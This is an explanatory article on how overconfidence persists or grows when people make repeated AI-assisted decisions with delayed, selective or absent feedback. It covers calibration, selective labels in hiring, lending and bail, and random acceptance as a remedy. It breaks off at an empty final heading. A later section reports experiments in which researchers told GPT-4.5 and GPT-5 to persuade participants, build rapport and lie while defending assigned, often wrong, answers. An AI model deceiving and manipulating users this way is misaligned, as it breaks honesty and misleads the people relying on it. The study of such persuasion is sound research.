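# How overconfidence persists or grows over repeated AI-assisted decisions when feedback is missing

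## What overconfidence means over a series of decisions

Overconfidence is the amount by which people's confidence in their judgements exceeds the accuracy of those judgements. A claims handler at an insurance company, for example, might decide forty claims a day. For each claim, an AI system reads the file and recommends either paying or calling in an investigator. The handler also reads the file and makes the final decision. She and the system form a human-AI team, which is a person and an AI system that contribute to the same decision, usually with the person deciding last. She seldom learns whether a decision was right, because an investigation takes months and nobody reopens a paid claim. After a year, she has decided several thousand claims. Her confidence in the AI, in herself or in the results may have grown or stayed the same, but either way she has had little chance to find out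 whether it is justified.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence here means a person's stated probability that an answer or decision is right. Accuracy is the share of answers or decisions that are right, and calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of those answers are right.

Most people are overconfident on hard questions. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a research programme that the US Office of Naval Research funded from 1980 to 1983, describes a typical result in which people's confidence averaged 80% but 65% of their answers were correct. Their overconfidence was therefore 15 percentage points. The gap was widest when people said they were 100% sure, because they were right about 80% of the time in those cases. Participants mostly answered general-knowledge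 questions without an adviser, so the figures illustrate the measure but do not predict how a claims handler will behave.

Overconfidence is the amount by which average confidence exceeds average accuracy, so a person can show none and still be poorly calibrated. The Perceptronics researchers gave 500 general-knowledge questions to eight academic experts on confidence judgements, all of whom knew the literature on overconfidence. The experts' average confidence was slightly below their average accuracy, but they were no better than untrained people at telling the questions they knew from the ones they did not. They had removed the overconfidence by lowering their confidence across all the questions.

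A person working with an AI has separate levels of confidence in the AI's advice, in their own unaided judgement, and in the joint decision. They can be right about the first two and badly wrong about the third. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of claims, the handler alone would be right on 65%, and she knows both figures. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree on 42.5% of claims, and if she settles these disagreements no better than chance, the joint decisions will be right 70% of the time. If she is 90% confident in the joint decisions, she is assuming that she picks the right answer in about 97% of disagreements. She is overconfident by 20 percentage points, entirely because she overestimates her skill at choosing between her own judgement and the AI's.

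### Four meanings of "compounding"

Over a series of decisions, overconfidence can be written as

g(t) = c(t) − a(t)

where c(t) is confidence at decision t and a(t) is accuracy at decision t. A single decision is simply right or wrong, so a(t) has to be an average, either over many people at the same point in the series or over a stretch of one person's decisions. Small samples make it unstable.

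People who say that overconfidence "compounds" may mean any of four things: g persists, staying about the same from the first decision to the last; g grows because confidence rises while accuracy does not; g grows because accuracy falls while confidence stays the same; or a constant g produces a growing total of unexpected errors. The table shows each case for 100 decisions, with any change spread evenly over the series.

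| What changes | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (g) | Errors expected | Errors made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 10 | 30 |
| Confidence rises | 90% to 98% | 70% | 20 to 28 points | 6 | 30 |
| Accuracy falls | 90% | 70% to 60% | 20 to 30 points | 10 | 35 |

The first row covers both persistence and accumulation. A handler who is 90% confident expects 10 errors in 100 decisions, but at 70% accuracy she makes 30. The 20 extra errors are the sum of g(t) over the series. After 1,000 decisions, there are 200 extra errors. An insurer that totals its losses will see the figure rise each month and may conclude that its staff are becoming more overconfident, even though g has not changed.

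As the handler's confidence rises, she expects fewer errors and may therefore recheck fewer files. Higher confidence does not cause errors by itself, but if she does check less, and her checks used to catch some of the AI's mistakes, accuracy also falls, and rising confidence and falling accuracy reinforce each other. This mechanism is plausible, but a rise in stated confidence is not enough to establish it.

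Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the person, such as harder questions. Perceptronics found that the gap between confidence and accuracy widens as questions get harder, because people adjust their confidence too little to how much they know. An earlier study seemed to show that people are less overconfident about future events than about past ones, but its questions about the future were also easier. Fischhoff and MacGregor, working on the Perceptronics programme, compared questions of similar difficulty in three experiments and found almost no difference. Similarly, a researcher who finds more overconfidence at the hundredth claim than at the first has to rule out the possibility that the later claims were harder.

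### Feedback, and what it takes to learn from it

Outcome feedback is information on whether a decision or a piece of advice was right. It is prompt if it arrives before the next decision of the same kind, as in a training exercise that shows the handler the correct answer after every file. It is delayed if further decisions come first, as when an investigator reports in June on a claim from February and the handler has since decided thousands more. It is selective if it arrives for only some decisions. If the company investigates only the claims she refers, she will learn when she wrongly suspected an honest customer but never when she paid a fraudulent claim. Feedback is absent if no outcomes arrive. Real jobs mix these conditions, and the handler's feedback is both delayed and selective.

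Researchers have seldom tracked what people learn over a series of AI-assisted decisions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two combined. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 decisions, no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 had any condition with feedback, and only three of those 10 tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. None experimentally varied whether people received feedback. An earlier survey by Lai and colleagues found feedback in 6 of 124 studies. Most of these studies therefore report average performance without feedback, and an average over trials cannot show whether overconfidence stayed the same or grew.

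An outcome can correct the handler's confidence only if she sees it, attributes it to the right cause, changes her belief accordingly, and then changes her later reliance, meaning how often she follows the AI's advice.

Outcomes are hard to attribute because they usually have several causes, as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out for job applications and business decisions. A missed fraud may be due to the AI's mistake, the handler's own lapse, or a forgery no one could have spotted. If she blames herself when the AI was at fault, she loses confidence in herself instead of in the AI.

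Delayed feedback makes it even harder to find the cause of a bad outcome. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 26 people each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI system advising on each. They saw their final score at the end of the round. The score depended most on when they sent out defensive aircraft. Players did better when they sent these out late and gradually than when they followed the defence AI's approach of sending them immediately in a batch. But after a bad round, players who kept the same defensive strategy often switched from attacking early to attacking late, which had comparatively little effect on the score.

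Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, with the players correcting a decision that had not caused the defeat. But they inferred this from the players' moves, and holding aircraft back after a heavy loss could also be ordinary caution. The players could also see a running score, and every round had the same kind of delay, so the experiment does not measure how much prompt feedback on each move would have helped. It does show that people reacted to a bad outcome without changing the more important decision.

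Even prompt feedback on the right question can fail to change people's beliefs about the AI or how much they rely on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with AI advice and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. It distinguishes three failures: the reported belief does not change, it changes in the right direction but by too little, or it changes but reliance does not. Participants reported exactly the same belief about the AI before and after feedback in 67.3% of cases. Some of these beliefs may still have changed, since people may round their slider answers or not bother to report a small change. Even so, the distinction is useful because the failures need different remedies. Clearer summaries of the AI's record may help someone whose belief has not changed, but will do little for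 someone who already knows that the AI is unreliable and follows it anyway.

### Why absent feedback predicts persistence

When no outcomes arrive, the handler gets no new information about the AI, herself or the joint decisions, so she has no reason to become more or less confident. If the claims, the AI and her own care also stay the same, c(t) and a(t) are constant, and g(t) is the same at the thousandth claim as at the first.

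A result from probability theory helps explain why the original error survives. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a person whose probabilities are consistent with one another should always expect to be well calibrated if she learns each case's outcome before judging the next. If she lacks those outcomes and the cases are exchangeable (their order makes no difference to her probabilities), she should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the cases as independent.

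That condition fails in an ordinary situation. Suppose the handler thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good system, right 90% of the time, or a poor one, right 50% of the time. Her confidence in any one recommendation is then 70%. She does not treat the cases as independent, because an error on one claim would make her suspect the poor system and expect more errors on others. Over a long series the AI will be right either about 90% or about 50% of the time, so she can be sure in advance that her 70% will not match its record. Feedback would move her confidence towards the true figure, but without it she stays at 70%. If the system is the poor one, she remains 20 points overconfident for as long as she works with it. Her reasoning is sound throughout, and the lack of feedback does not widen the gap. A gap between confidence and accuracy in a study without feedback therefore does not prove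 bad reasoning, although Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the many findings of overconfidence would hold up.

The limited evidence on trends is consistent with this. Jones and colleagues found no systematic change across trials in how often an AI adviser persuaded participants who received no feedback, though this measures reliance, not g itself. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

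Overconfidence can still grow without feedback in two ways. First, accuracy can fall while confidence stays the same. If fraudsters change their methods or the AI's recommendations get worse, a handler who sees no outcomes stays 90% confident. This can happen even if she makes no mistake in how she handles evidence. Second, her confidence can rise, but only if she takes some signal other than outcomes as evidence, such as the AI's agreement with her, its confident wording, or the fact that nothing seems to have gone wrong.

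A signal is evidence that a decision was right only if it is more likely after a right decision than after a wrong one. Customers' silence after a claim is paid does not meet this condition, because neither an honest customer nor a fraudster complains about being paid. Suppose that in training a claims handler checked 20 of the AI's recommendations and found 15 of them right, which matches its true accuracy of 75%. Over the next weeks she follows its advice to pay 50 claims, hears no complaints, and counts all 50 recommendations as correct. Her tally is now 65 out of 70, and her confidence in the AI has risen from 75% to 93%. The AI's accuracy is still 75%, so she is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

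## Screening decisions: outcomes that are late or never seen

Many decisions hide the evidence that they were wrong, as paying a fraudulent claim does. A company never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, a bank never learns whether a declined borrower would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial. These are screening decisions, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone will see. The people who make them often get plenty of feedback, but only on the cases they accepted.

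### How a poor judge earns a good record

In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people are very confident in judgements that research had shown to be poor. Some studies of clinical prediction, for instance, had found that the predictions had no validity. In *Confidence in Judgment*, they traced this confidence, known as the illusion of validity, to ordinary experience. Their mathematical model describes someone who judges cases, acts on the judgements, and later uses the outcomes to decide how good the judgements were.

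They summarised the model three years later in a review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981). Rejected cases have no visible outcomes, and accepted cases can turn out well for reasons unrelated to good judgement. The model includes the base rate (the share of all candidates who would succeed), the selection ratio (the share accepted) and the treatment effect (the change that acceptance itself makes to a candidate's chance of success).

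Suppose a hiring panel uses an AI system to score 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom would succeed in the job. The panel accepts the 500 with the highest scores. The scores don't predict success, so these 500 are no more likely to succeed than the rest.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Rejected | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The panel sees only the first row, where 60% of its recruits succeed, the same as the base rate. If the company's training and support add 20 percentage points, the panel sees 400 of the 500 succeed. It never sees the 300 rejected applicants who would also have succeeded. Judged by who would have succeeded without the support, the panel was right about 300 of the people it accepted and 200 of those it rejected, or 50% of the total. Tossing a coin would have done as well, and accepting everyone would have been right 60% of the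 time.

If the support counts as part of the job, the panel's accuracy is still 50%. The same support would have helped the people the panel turned away, and 400 of them would have succeeded. The panel was therefore right about 400 acceptances and 100 rejections.

If the panel takes its 80% success rate as the accuracy of its decisions, it is overconfident by 30 points. This overconfidence can build gradually. Suppose the panel starts out 50% confident and gives that initial estimate as much weight as 100 observed cases. After 100 recruits, 80 of whom succeed, its confidence is 65%. After 500 recruits, it is 75%. Its accuracy has stayed at 50%, so its overconfidence has grown from zero to 25 points. With no outcomes at all, the panel would have stayed at 50% confidence and been well calibrated, so selective feedback can be worse than none.

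The selection ratio matters as soon as the score has some value. Course slides from the Personality Project, a psychology site, give a formula that links these quantities to validity, the correlation φ between a yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome. Rearranged, the formula gives the success rate among accepted candidates as

h = BR + φ√(BR(1 − BR)(1 − SR)/SR)

where BR is the base rate and SR the selection ratio. With a worthless score, φ is zero and h equals the base rate. With a weak but real score, h rises as the panel becomes choosier. The next table keeps the base rate at 60% and φ at 0.2, and leaves out any effect of support.

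| Share accepted | Success rate the panel sees | Share of all decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 52% |
| 10% | 89% | 48% |

As the panel tightens its standards, its visible record improves while its decisions get worse, because most of the people it now rejects would have succeeded. A real score's φ would also shift somewhat with the cut-off, so the figures are only a guide to the direction of the change. Support can also easily be mistaken for skill. The panel with the worthless score reaches an 80% success rate through training alone. Without any support, a panel that accepts half its applicants would need a φ of about 0.41 to reach the same rate.

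*Behavioral Decision Theory* illustrates the treatment effect with an everyday example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If better service earns bigger tips, the tips will confirm his predictions even if he has no skill at judging customers.

People could in principle allow for all this, but they often do not. One reason, according to *Behavioral Decision Theory*, is that people store outcomes as frequencies, not as probabilities. The review draws here on experiments by the psychologist William Estes with simulated opinion polls. A recruiter remembers many successful recruits, but to work out her success rate she would also have to recall the failures, and to judge her rejections she would need outcomes that no one recorded. The review reports that, under a wide range of conditions in the model, "overconfidence in poor judgment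 can be learned and maintained", meaning that it can grow and persist. Because this result comes from a model, it shows that experience can produce overconfidence in this way but not how often it does.

### Selective labels in bail, lending and hiring

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are recorded. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this problem for machine learning in 2017. They showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about alternative decisions. Medical researchers had long known about a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test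 have a confirmed diagnosis.

The hiring panel cannot tell from its records how often its decisions were right. Without the company's support, 300 of the 500 recruits succeed. The panel was then right 80% of the time if every rejected applicant would have failed, but only 30% of the time if they all would have succeeded. Its records are consistent with any rate in that range, and narrowing it would take assumptions or new kinds of data, not another decade of the same records.

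*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that two assumptions are enough to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. The first is that people whose outcomes are visible are no different from people with the same recorded details whose outcomes are not visible. The second is that every kind of person has a real chance of appearing in the data. Without such assumptions, the paper obtains only a range of possible answers for the cases it studies.

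The first assumption fails when the human decision-maker knows something that is not in the database. Suppose 100 defendants have identical criminal records. Forty have relatives in court who promise to bring them back for trial, and 90% of these defendants would return. Half of the other 60 would return. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the 40. A model trained on the released defendants then estimates that 90% of people with this record return, while the true figure for all 100 is 66%. A judge who trusts that estimate for every such defendant is overconfident in the AI by 24 points. As long as judges release only the defendants with relatives in court, each year's data will appear to confirm the 90% estimate. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses bail as an example of this problem and warns that ignoring such hidden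 factors makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading.

Retraining does not necessarily correct a model's overconfidence. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 95% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed applicants will repay, when the true figures are 80% and 75%. The bank lends only to salaried applicants. Retraining on their repayments lowers the salaried estimate to 80%, but the self-employed estimate stays at 30% because the bank has no self-employed borrowers. A loan officer who relies on the model is 70% confident that each self-employed applicant would default, and she is right 25% of the time. Yet a calibration check on the bank's borrowers would now show a perfect match between predicted and actual repayment rates, which gives her a reason to trust the model more.

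Psychologists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Learners who choose options they rate highly and avoid the others will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) proves that the bias remains even if learners choose the disfavoured option less often rather than avoid it entirely, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule also end up too pessimistic. A bank that makes a few loans to self-employed applicants would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

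*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) mathematically analyses what happens when organisations repeatedly retrain an AI system. The decision-maker deploys a model, accepts the people who score above a threshold, observes outcomes only for them, and trains the next model. In one example, the model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom have the same outcome, so the new data cannot correct an error about anyone else. The paper proves that a model retrained on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the one that repeated training on everybody's outcomes would produce, even if the model does not affect how people behave.

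When the model affects behaviour, the data can become even narrower. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies the feedback loops that arise in automated decisions and reviews 27 papers to check the classification. In what it calls a sampling loop, decisions change who applies, and one group might disappear from the applicants. If self-employed people stop applying, the bank cannot correct its estimate for them even after it lowers the threshold.

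Simulations give some idea of how much missing outcomes reduce accuracy. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) modelled the screening of calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where an outcome exists only if a call handler decides that the agency should look into the case. The researchers trained several models on the screened-in cases alone and then tested them on all cases, which was possible because every outcome in the simulation was known. Every model did worse than it did with complete data, except one that predicted only the handlers' decisions, which are always recorded. The paper's proposed method, which combines experts' decisions with observed outcomes, did best except in the situation where it is known to fail. Such a method can also copy any bias in the experts' judgements into the model.

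These studies concern what models and statisticians can learn, so they establish the conditions for overconfidence without measuring anyone's confidence. Unlike a fully automated system, a human-AI team can get corrective evidence when the person overrides the AI. If a loan officer lends to an applicant the AI recommended rejecting, she will eventually see whether that applicant repays. She will have picked these applicants for a reason, so they are not a fair sample of the people the AI would reject, but their outcomes still provide some evidence. If she comes to trust the AI and overrides it less often, she sees fewer of these outcomes and loses evidence that might have reduced her reliance on it.

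### Filling in the outcomes that never arrive

The calculations above leave unseen outcomes blank, but people may fill them in. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied how selective feedback affects decisions and memory. Contrary to a common worry, people who had learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse. They had also reconstructed their experience from general knowledge of the task, rather than only recording the outcomes they had seen.

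A later paper, *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010), examined the reconstruction more closely in three experiments. Whether participants saw an outcome depended in some conditions on their own decision, as in hiring, and in others on the outcome itself, as when only failures lead to complaints. The researchers compared possible explanations using a model in which people judge a new case by its similarity to cases they remember. The results favoured the idea that when people don't see a case's outcome, they store the case in memory with the outcome they think most likely.

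This could explain why performance holds up. A recruiter who knows that most applicants are capable can assume that many of those she rejected would have done well, which offsets the biased sample. Even a poor guess may leave her decisions unchanged. Suppose she thinks that each applicant she rejects has a 60% chance of failing. If she stores every one of them as a failure, she will remember a 100% failure rate for such applicants. She would reject them at either rate, so her accuracy is the same.

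Her confidence may be quite different. The earlier panel accepted 500 people on a worthless score and, without any support for recruits, saw 300 of them succeed. If it also remembers all 500 rejected applicants as failures, it is treating its guesses about them as evidence that the guesses were correct. It will then count 800 of its 1,000 decisions as right, when the true number is 500. With support for recruits, its count rises to 900.

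Filling in could therefore raise confidence even when no outcomes arrive. The experiments support the first step, that people store likely outcomes as if they had happened. The second step, that these flattering memories raise confidence, is an inference, and it might not happen to a recruiter who remembers which outcomes she only assumed.

### Six hundred decisions before the first correction

Outcomes may come too late to prevent many mistakes. Suppose a loan officer makes 50 decisions a month and learns the outcome of each after a year. She makes 600 decisions before she learns the first outcome. If she is 90% confident in each decision but right on only 70% of them, she expects 60 errors and makes 180.

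This example assumes, for simplicity, that she eventually learns the outcome of every decision, including those for applicants she turned down. The first month's outcomes would then show about 15 errors where she expected 5. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so she could detect a 20-point gap from a single month's results if she added them up. A smaller gap would take longer to detect. If she were 85% accurate, she would need about 150 outcomes to distinguish the excess errors from chance. Those would take three more months to come in, and by then she would have made 750 decisions.

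Late outcomes may also concern an outdated version of the AI. If the bank updates its AI every six months, each outcome she sees comes from a version that the bank replaced at least six months earlier. If the AI has since improved or worsened, these outcomes may lead her to trust it too little or too much.

While a loan officer waits to learn which loans will default, her overconfidence should persist for the same reason as when feedback is absent. It can grow if she counts unfinished cases as successes. Suppose 20% of a batch of loans will default within a year, at an even rate. After three months, 5% have defaulted and 95% are in good standing. If she takes 95% as the share of good loans, she is 15 points too optimistic, and she has a report that appears to support her. Recent loans always look better than they are, so the overestimate will be especially large at a bank that is expanding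 quickly, because more of its loans are new.

Psychologists have varied the delay of feedback in laboratory learning tasks, such as sorting visual patterns, but these tasks differ greatly from a year of lending with an AI adviser. No published experiment appears to have compared prompt with delayed outcomes for people who receive AI advice. The share of overconfidence in AI-assisted work that is due to delay is therefore unknown, and the calculations here show only how many decisions have delayed feedback.

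### Accepting some cases at random

The direct remedy for selective feedback is to accept a random sample of the cases that the team would otherwise reject. The hiring panel could draw 50 of its 500 rejected applicants by lottery, give them the same training and support as its other recruits, and compare the two groups. If the score is worthless, about 40 of the 50 will succeed, the same 80% as among applicants with high scores. Since both groups received the support, it cannot explain the result, and the panel learns that its score adds nothing. Each person drawn represents ten rejected applicants, so 40 successes also imply that about 400 of the 500 would have succeeded with support.

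The usual statistical corrections cannot replace the lottery. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that these corrections generally assume every individual has some chance of entering the data. This is seldom true of screening, because the people whom human judges find easiest to reject never appear in the data. A lottery gives them that chance, whereas managers who make occasional exceptions will choose the most promising of the rejected.

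With 50 cases, the margin of error on the success rate is about 11 percentage points either way. That is small enough to show that a panel was wrong to expect half of them to fail, but too large to detect a score that adds 5 points to the success rate. To halve the margin, the panel would have to accept 200 cases instead of 50.

How much the panel loses by running the test depends on how good the score is. If the score is worthless, the people drawn by lottery do as well as anyone else, and the panel loses nothing by giving them places. If it is good, and only 30% of the rejected would succeed even with support, then 35 of the 50 fail. Panels with good scores therefore lose the most by running the test, although they need it least, and they cannot know their scores are good until they have run it. *Behavioral Decision Theory* makes the same point about the waiter. To find out whether he can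 predict tips, he would have to give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his predictions are accurate, he loses money. According to the review, people who understand this dilemma may still choose not to learn, since the loss is immediate and the benefit comes later.

In lending, even a small test can be expensive. A bank that earns £500 on each repaid loan and loses £5,000 on each default would lose £85,000 on 50 random loans if 60% of the borrowers repaid. The borrowers who defaulted would also be harmed, because they would be left with debts they could not pay.

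Whether random acceptance is defensible depends largely on which decision produces the missing information and who bears the risk. An insurer can learn about paid claims by investigating a random sample of them, which takes some staff time and inconveniences some honest customers. A hospital can offer a definitive test to a random sample of patients it considers low-risk, if the test is safe and the patients agree. A child-protection agency could look into a random sample of the calls it would normally screen out. This would leave no child less protected, but it would put some families through an intrusive inquiry only because they were picked at random. Bail is the hardest case. To learn about the defendants it detains, a court would have to release some whom it considers dangerous, and the people they might harm would have no say. But because the court lacks this information, innocent defendants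 who would have returned for trial wait in jail.

A compromise is to hold the lottery only among cases close to the cut-off, where the decision-maker has little reason to prefer one person to another. This limits the harm and partly answers the fairness objection, because the people in the lottery have nearly equal claims. But it also limits what anyone can learn, because self-employed applicants whom the bank's model puts at 30% would be too far below the cut-off to enter the lottery. They would still have no chance of getting a loan and showing that the estimate is wrong.

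## An adviser that is always wrong, with and without feedback

The hiring panel learns how its recruits turn out, but someone who asks a chatbot about history or a quarrel with a friend may never learn whether the answer was right. Jones and colleagues compared the two situations in four online experiments. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation with an AI adviser, and others never did. The adviser's accuracy ranged from always right to always wrong.

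### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. For example, they had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0% to 100%. The questions were hard, and in Experiment 1 participants got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing at random.

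They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each. The adviser was GPT-4.5, a large language model from OpenAI. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend in every conversation and instructed it to persuade the participant, build rapport and lie if that helped. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. After each conversation, they answered the question again and rated their confidence again.

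The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It defended the correct answer all four times for one group, twice for another and never for the third. The researchers picked questions that the participant had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so the always-right adviser opposed the two wrong answers and the always-wrong adviser the two right ones.

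The fifth conversation tested whether this record affected how participants responded to the adviser, which now disagreed with every participant. In Experiments 1 and 2, the topic was a question the participant had been very unsure about, and the researchers randomly chose either one the participant had got right or one they had got wrong. The adviser was therefore right in about half of these conversations, whatever its earlier record. The main measure was the share of participants who adopted its answer.

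Some people would have switched without any persuasion. Someone with no idea of the answer might switch half the time on a second attempt, while someone who is certain never would. Jones and colleagues set the probability of a chance switch at

(1 − c)/2

where c is the participant's initial confidence, written as a fraction. Average initial confidence in the fifth conversation of Experiment 1 was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. Only persuasion above that rate counts as the adviser's influence.

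### What feedback changed

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In Experiment 2, another 128 students followed the same procedure but never learned the answers. Because these experiments took place at different times, the two groups might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the fifth conversation much harder for the adviser, which had to argue against the correct answer the participant was most confident about. Initial confidence in these answers averaged 95%, and the chance rate was below 3%.

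The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. For Experiment 3, it includes only those who had full conversations.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

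People who got feedback relied more on an adviser that had been right, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the last row, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better than the always-right one, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

Even with feedback, people still often followed the bad adviser. During the first four conversations of Experiment 1, its success rate in changing people's minds fell from 56% to 35%. It then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because people were much less sure of their answers to that question. By then they had learned four times that the adviser was wrong, and they rated their willingness to follow it in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. The always-wrong adviser's success rate fell to a level not clearly above chance only in Experiment 3, where people had feedback and were nearly certain of a correct answer.

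The other half of the participants in Experiment 3 had no conversations and instead saw a one-line hint that named one answer as correct, without giving reasons. With feedback, 25% followed the hint if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive overall, but feedback had much the same effect on conversations and hints. People may have learned whether the adviser's answer was a useful clue without forming any closer relationship with the adviser.

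### From unsure to nearly 90% sure

These percentages measure reliance, but the confidence ratings also allow an estimate of overconfidence. The formula for chance switching treats 0% on the slider as a coin toss between the two answers, which would make a rating of c equivalent to a probability of (1 + c)/2 that the answer is right. The low ratings suggest that many participants used the slider this way, because anyone who thought their answer had a 21% chance of being right would have chosen the other one.

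In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, which implies that the perceived probability of being correct rose from about 60% to 88%. Accuracy went from 51% to 47%, so overconfidence in the joint decision increased from about 10 points to 41. If we instead treat the slider ratings as ordinary probabilities, people went from 30 points of underconfidence to 29 points of overconfidence.

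The choice of questions largely explains why accuracy didn't improve. Half of the participants began with the right answer and half with the wrong one, and the adviser disagreed with all of them, so switching lost about as many correct answers as it gained. People also had unusually little confidence in their answers to these questions, which left plenty of room for it to rise. For both reasons, 41 points is not an estimate of how overconfident people usually are after talking to an AI. But the design didn't force participants to become confident, because they could have switched answers and stayed unsure.

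The increase also happened within one conversation, so it does not show that overconfidence grows over a series of decisions. Experiment 1 measured how much a fifth conversation raised people's confidence in the adviser's answer, after four conversations with or without feedback. When the adviser had always been right, confidence rose by an average of 48 points, for example from a 40% chance that the answer was right to an 88% chance. When the adviser had always been wrong, confidence rose by 19 points with feedback and 45 points without it.

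If each group started from its experiment's average confidence, people with feedback ended up giving the always-wrong adviser's final answer about a 59% chance of being right, while people without feedback gave it about 84%. Since the adviser was right about half the time in this conversation, people were overconfident in its advice by roughly 9 percentage points with feedback and 34 without.

Feedback gave no such protection against an adviser whose advice got worse. In the fifth conversation of Experiment 1, the adviser with a perfect record persuaded 96% of the people it steered towards a false answer. They had good reason to trust it after four accurate reports about its past, and no warning that it would now be wrong half the time.

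In Experiment 3, the adviser did damage mainly by making people less accurate. Everyone had a correct answer before the fifth conversation or hint. Afterwards, 71% still had one, averaged over all the conditions, while confidence fell only from 95% to 81%. On a probability scale, that confidence corresponds to being about 90% sure, so people were overconfident by roughly 20 points.

### Reliance started high and stayed there

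People relied heavily on the adviser from the beginning, and without feedback they kept doing so. Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and to trust the adviser only once it had proved reliable. In Experiment 2, the adviser's success in changing people's minds showed no upward or downward trend over the first four conversations in any group. This persistent reliance leaves people as exposed to bad advice in the fifth conversation as in the first.

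The evidence against growth is weaker than the evidence for persistence. Each participant disagreed with the adviser in only two of the first four conversations, so the figure for any one conversation comes from about half of the group. In the always-wrong group of Experiment 2, that is about 18 people, which gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. Reliance could have grown by a few points per conversation undetected.

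In Experiment 3, the always-right adviser's success in disagreements did rise among people who got no feedback, from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations. However, the 100% figure is based on only 18 disagreements, and success fell to 38% on the harder fifth question. The adviser was also right in all four conversations, so following it more often made people more accurate. The always-wrong adviser showed no comparable increase.

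The researchers concluded that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. They tested this directly in Experiment 4, in which people received feedback and the adviser was GPT-5. When GPT-5's record was perfect, its success rate in disagreements was 83% in the first conversation and 90% in the fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was larger, from 74% to 90%, in a comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was right, but this result was only just statistically significant and became weaker with a different baseline.

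Experiment 3 suggests that people can also gain trust in the adviser. In the fifth conversation, 67% of those who knew about the adviser's perfect record gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38% of those who had had four equally good conversations without feedback. With roughly 50 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 29-point increase in reliance after good news about the adviser was about as large as the decrease after bad news. In Experiments 1 and 4, the adviser already persuaded about 80% of people at the start, which left little room for reliance to rise.

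### People trusted human advisers less

Experiment 4 also tested whether people would trust any adviser this much. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online. Some got advice from GPT-5, and others from another participant who had the same instructions to persuade. The researchers did not tell the 263 people making decisions whether their adviser was a person or GPT-5.

Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The gap appeared in the first conversation, where people sided with the AI in 83% of disagreements and with the humans in 50%. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, too close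 to show any effect.

People may have trusted the human advisers less because their explanations were worse, so this result does not prove that people prefer machines. The human advisers often knew little about the answers they had to defend, and their messages had a median length of 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Everyone in Experiment 4 also received feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether people without feedback would keep following a bad human adviser as readily as a bad AI.

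### How far the results carry

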